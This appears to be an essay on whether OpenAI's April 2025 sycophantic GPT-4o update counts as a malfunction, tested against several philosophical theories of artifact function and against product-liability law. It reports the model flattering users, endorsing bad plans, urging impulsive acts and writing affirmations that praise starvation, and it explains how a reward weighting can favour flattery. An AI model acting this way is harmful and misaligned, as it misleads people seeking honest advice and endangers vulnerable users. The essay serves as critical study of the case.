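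An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody sets out to reward flattery. Suppose the reward for an answer combines two scores:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

For example, a candid answer might have a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight w of 0.2 and the main score has the remaining 0.8, the candid answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever w is above one third. OpenAI has not published its formula, but its engineers choose the signals and their weights, and training then favors the answers that score higher.

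Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, and tried the update on a small number of users. The results generally looked good, and these users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model reported that this one felt slightly off, though their concern was more with its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the good test results and user response, despite these testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

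OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

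OpenAI wrote that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT supplied them, including one that praised "the clean burn of hunger."

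### Four standards for one model

At least four standards could settle whether this was a malfunction:

| Standard | Who sets it | Verdict on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | OpenAI's engineers, in code | Success, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Written specification | OpenAI, in a public document | Failure |
| The user's purpose | Each user, in each conversation | Success for some people, failure for others |
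| Public expectations | Nobody in particular | Failure |

The training objective is the most exact standard for judging the model, but the least useful. If the model earned high rewards, it did what training selected it to do, and it would be hard to fault under a theory that derives functions from training history. But OpenAI valued thumbs-up ratings only as evidence that an answer had helped someone, and this evidence was misleading.

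OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The document explicitly discouraged sycophancy before April 2025, and OpenAI had used it in training. The company concedes that stating its goals was not enough, because it had no test for sycophancy. The expert testers knew the Model Spec well, and their impressions came closer to revealing the problem than any of the measurements did.

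Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leads to the same verdict. It tells Claude not to flatter people, and to let them rely on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. It explains its reasons at length and leaves more to Claude's judgment than a list of rules would. This should help in situations nobody foresaw, but makes it harder to show that a particular answer broke the standard. Anthropic also expects that Claude will not fit the document in every respect. Such a document describes what developers are aiming for, and they have to find out afterward how close they came.

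The update made GPT-4o worse for someone who wanted an honest opinion of a business plan, but may have made it better for someone who wanted encouragement. One person can also want both, such as a writer who asks for criticism but hopes for praise. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. That is a reasonable criticism of its measurements, but it also means the company was judging what its users would want in the long run.

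The public's standard is the hardest to identify because nobody has written it down. Commenting on OpenAI's first announcement, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who was not involved in making the model, called the behavior a bug in ChatGPT's personality. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, called it manipulation and complained that the model told people they were divine. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a possible matter for regulators. These are only a few opinions, and people with no complaint had less reason to write. The public also includes people who never use ChatGPT but may be affected when someone else acts on its advice.

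### A competent user and a failed attempt

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what a malfunction is. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, requires two things:

- the artifact fails to perform its intended function, which must be physically possible to perform
- this happens when a competent operator tries to use it for that function, under conditions its makers designed it for

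These conditions exclude a car that has run out of fuel and a computer in the hands of a two-year-old. They also exclude an amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies, because no amulet can do that. But a faulty design can cause a malfunction. One of Baker's examples is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision.

OpenAI wrote that it wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. If someone asks whether to leave a job and start a company, and the model praises a hopeless plan, it has failed to help with the decision. The previous version could presumably have done better, so the failure was avoidable. If the person asked a clear question, both conditions for a malfunction are met.

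The person who asked for affirmations about hunger is a more awkward case. That user was not trying to explore an idea or make a decision, so by Baker's second condition the answer might not be a malfunction, although it is among the worst on record from those few days. OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, but that would be a poor reason to say such conversations were outside the conditions it had designed for. The company was already testing its models' answers to questions about suicide and health, and it offered ChatGPT to the public for conversation on almost any subject, so few conversations fall outside those conditions.

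Baker also treats a malfunction as an event that occurs when somebody tries to use the artifact. Toyoshima and Jansen's *Malfunctioning Artifacts* describes a distinction from Jansen's earlier work that fits the update better. A car with a fuel-soaked spark plug *has* a malfunction even while it sits in the garage, because it would not start if someone tried, but it *is malfunctioning* only when someone turns the key. Similarly, the updated model had its fault even while it was correctly answering a chemistry question. It also had the fault before release, when testers could have found it before it affected the public.

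### Plans for using ChatGPT

Baker's account depends on what makers intend a thing to do. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, start instead with what people do with it. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) defines a use plan as a series of actions that involves objects and leads to a goal. The plan for a coffee maker includes filling it with water and putting grounds in the filter. Designers construct these plans and communicate them, often along with a new object.

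On this account, someone is justified in calling a capacity of an object its function if three conditions hold. They believe that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. They can support these beliefs with evidence. And they have either passed the plan on to others or learned it from someone who got it from the designer. An object can therefore have several functions. An aspirin tablet, for example, is a painkiller under a plan to take a high dose against pain and a blood thinner under a plan to take a low daily dose against blood clots.

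Houkes and Vermaas call a use proper if society recognizes the plan behind it, usually because acknowledged experts designed that plan. They call a use effective if the plan is a rational way to reach the goal. A malfunction is possible because a proper use can be ineffective.

By 2025, many people had a plan for getting advice from ChatGPT, which was to describe their situation, read the answer and take it into account. That plan depends on the model's capacity to disagree with them. The update weakened that capacity, though the model still worked well under a plan for getting encouragement. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it beforehand. People seeking advice kept following a plan that had become less effective, and they had little chance of noticing because an answer that agrees with you is not an obvious sign of trouble.

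*Technical Functions* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2010) also counts users as designers if they think of a new use, as parents do when they leave a telephone next to a sleeping child so that they can listen in. OpenAI had not seen as much use of ChatGPT for personal advice a year earlier. The plan to use it this way came largely from users, and once OpenAI recognized the plan and promised to treat it with care, it had a good claim to be a proper use.

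Vermaas and Houkes admit that functions become indefinite when an object has many open-ended uses, as a mobile phone does. ChatGPT is a more extreme case. If its functions depend on users' plans, nearly any answer will count as a failure under some plan and a success under another. Judging answers only by proper uses helps, but somebody then has to decide which plans society recognizes.

Another objection, which Manganini (2025) reports from Hurshman in *Bias and Miscomputation*, is that the designers of an opaque model can't have the beliefs this account requires, because they don't know how the model does its job. One reply is that people can have good evidence of what something does without knowing the mechanism, as doctors did with aspirin before 1971. Hurshman answers that such evidence can become unreliable when circumstances change. The GPT-4o update gives him some support, because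 OpenAI's test results covered particular questions and a small number of users, and were a poor guide to how the model would treat people who confided in it.

### Doing too little and doing something extra

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two kinds of malfunction. A dysfunction is when an object does its job less reliably or less well than one can expect of its type, such as a camera that takes no pictures. A misfunction is when an object can do its job but also has an unwanted effect, such as a camera that takes good pictures but burns your hand.

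Floridi and colleagues count an unwanted effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because other ovens don't scorch floors. People accept that gasoline cars pollute as long as no comparable car runs without polluting. They expect this to change as cleaner cars become widely available at similar cost.

The updated GPT-4o seems to have had both faults. It did its job but added something unwanted when it opened a correct answer with a gushing compliment, and it failed to give the advice someone needed when it endorsed a bad plan. Floridi and colleagues might classify all of this as misfunction, because they separate an object's function from constraints on how it performs that function. A camera's function is to take pictures, and not burning the photographer is a constraint. They argue that trying to include every such constraint in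 the function would produce a list that ends with "and so on." Much of the Model Spec consists of constraints in this sense, but in a conversation they are hard to separate from the function, because advice that always agrees with the user is hardly advice.

Floridi and colleagues then argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction in either way. All copies contain the same instructions, so no copy can be worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them, every copy adds correctly. The mistake is in the design, and the programmer is responsible. A program as a type can misfunction, but only in comparison with another program that does the same job without the unwanted effect.

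On this view, no running copy of the updated model malfunctioned, since they all had the same weights and the same tendency to flatter. The update as a type did misfunction, because a better program was possible. Such comparisons usually require imagining the better program, but OpenAI had this one in storage and restored it within about a day. The comparison also suggests how much flattery counts as a misfunction. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the older version probably flattered users too. As long as no comparable model did better, its flattery was an unwanted side effect, like exhaust from a gasoline car. It becomes a misfunction once developers can make equally capable models that flatter less.

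The argument about copies works less well for a trained network. In the multiplication example, the programmer's mistake is visible in the code as an addition sign, but nobody wrote an instruction telling GPT-4o to flatter. If we judge the model by what its weights make it do, as Floridi and colleagues judge the adding program, then it was working correctly as a flatterer, and any other model would also be working correctly, whatever it did. They would trace the error to a design decision, and the most likely one is how much users' ratings counted in training. But that decision was not mistaken in the same way as writing a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them.

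In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute the argument even for ordinary software. They say it assumes that engineers completely control what their programs do and that a program is self-contained. In 2008, for example, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start, and thousands of computers would no longer start up. Floridi and colleagues blame the update's design, but one could also blame Windows for letting a game interfere with such a file. In a summary of their paper, de Haas and Houkes write that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

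The flattery also depended on more than the model's weights. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory made it worse, so the same weights could produce more flattery for one person than for another. On Sunday night, before it had replaced the model, OpenAI reduced the flattery by rewriting the system prompt, which left the weights unchanged.

### A model with no specification of its own

Floridi and colleagues judge software against a specification that exists before the program. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a trained model has no such specification. They divide a machine-learning system into the training data, the training program and the learned model. People write the training program to a specification, but nobody specifies the learned model's function and then builds the model to match.

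They therefore sort errors by where they arise. A fault in the data or the training program is a design error of the whole system. The learned model can make prediction errors, where its output is wrong, and errors of justification, where its output is right for a bad reason. Their example is a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because many of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

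The update's reward signals would be a design error in this scheme. The idea of an error of justification also applies, because a flatterer is often right. If a user's plan is sensible, a candid model and a flattering one will both approve of it, so a test of mostly sensible plans will not distinguish them. The flattering model's approval is still worthless as advice, because the model would have approved of a foolish plan too.

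OpenAI's Model Spec sets out what its models are supposed to do, and the update to GPT-4o departed from it. Buda and colleagues are right that engineers did not derive the model from such a statement step by step, as a programmer derives code from requirements. So one can't find the cause by looking for a line where somebody mistranslated the Model Spec. But the Model Spec was still a specification for GPT-4o, in the sense that the finished model could be judged against it.

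Buda and colleagues do apply such standards when they consider the system's designers and users, and they distinguish two further kinds of error. An implementation miscomputation occurs when some part of the system carries out the designer's intentions badly. An instruction miscomputation occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. In one test, they asked an image generator for a person holding a knife and got cartoon characters holding wooden spoons, apparently because of a filter against violent or biased pictures. They class this as both kinds of error.

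The two standards give different results for the affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT did what the user had asked, so there was no instruction miscomputation, but it went against what OpenAI intended. When someone asks for harsh criticism and gets praise, the model goes against both. This describes the case more precisely than Baker's conditions allow, but it doesn't settle which standard should take priority in the difficult cases, where a user wants something the developer does not want to give.

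Buda and colleagues hold that an unplanned use becomes an error only when the specification explicitly forbids it, and that specifications change as such uses spread. The Japanese retiree Tatsuo Horiuchi began painting landscapes with Excel's drawing tools, and the developers later promoted the technique and improved the tools. In the same year, a student in Manila used a feature of Microsoft's software to spread a virus by email, and the company later blocked that use. By this rule, the flattery was an error in April 2025 because the Model Spec already discouraged it. But if enough people had enjoyed the flattery and OpenAI had edited the document to permit it, it would have become correct. The framework describes how standards change, but it offers no way to object when they change for the worse.

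### What "supportive" means

In her thesis, Manganini goes further and questions whether a designer's intentions can settle what a program is supposed to do at all. She relies on a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines an odd operation, quaddition, that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5:

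x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All the sums this person has ever done fit both operations. Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that they meant addition by "plus", so that they should now answer 125 to 68 + 57, and not 5. The skeptic considers past answers, mental images and dispositions, and argues that none of them settles the question.

Manganini applies this to theories that define a program's function as whatever its specification states. A specification is a text, so its meaning depends on what its author meant by the words. If no fact determines what the author meant, no fact determines which function the program is supposed to carry out. She concludes that correctness must have another source, and suggests agreement among the people who design, build, regulate and use the system.

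Her example is a pair of traffic lights at a crossing, whose specification requires at least one to be red at all times. A small hardware fault keeps both lights red for a few extra seconds. Pedestrians begin to cross during the pause, others copy them, and eventually the designer may make the pause official. The designer first saw the pause as a fault, even though the lights were working well for the pedestrians.

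OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful. Kripke's question applies to "supportive", which could mean encouraging people in what is good for them or in whatever they propose. Both readings call for the same answers as long as people propose sensible things. They call for different answers when someone proposes to celebrate hunger, just as addition and quaddition give different answers at 57.

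One could reply that OpenAI's staff knew what they meant by "supportive", since they didn't have to consult the public before deciding that a chatbot should not praise starvation. Kripke's skeptic would answer that this reaction also fits many rules and cannot show what they had meant earlier. The skeptic's argument may be impossible to refute, but it applies equally to every word anyone has used, including those in users' requests, so it gives no special reason to distrust designers. The ordinary vagueness of "supportive" is a more practical problem, and OpenAI can reduce it with examples and tests.

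Judging correctness by agreement among users also gives an odd result in this case. On April 24, the automated tests, the trial users and OpenAI's own decision to release the update all counted in its favor, and only a few testers were uneasy. By April 28, opinion had turned. If agreement makes a system correct, the model may have gone from working to malfunctioning between those dates, although its weights were the same on both days. Manganini could fairly answer that a small trial is not agreement among everyone concerned, and that there was no agreement to begin with because some testers were unhappy. But then nobody could have said before the release, when OpenAI most needed to know, whether the model was working properly.

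### Who has the last word

A developer's written specification seems the best available standard for saying that this model malfunctioned. It existed before the update, anyone could read it, and it applies to answers that nobody had foreseen. It also explains how a model can do everything its training rewarded and still fail. But the developer can rewrite it. If OpenAI had deleted the passage on sycophancy a week before the update, the affirmations about hunger would have been just as bad for someone with an eating disorder. A specification can settle whether a model does what its makers said it should, but users and the public must be able to question whether the makers were right to want that.

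Legally, that question is not up to the manufacturer. Musser (2025) describes the traditional position of software in US tort law as near-immunity, but people have begun to sue over chatbots as defectively designed products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim against Character.AI proceed insofar as it concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbots expressed. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide before the flattering update sued OpenAI in California over the design of GPT-4o. Under California law, they can establish a defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products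 put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider foreseeable uses and any ability of the product to go on learning. A developer therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that the model did what training rewarded, or even that it followed the company's specification. But these rules compensate people for harm, so users would have no grounds to sue over most of what the update did, such as telling them that their ordinary ideas were brilliant.
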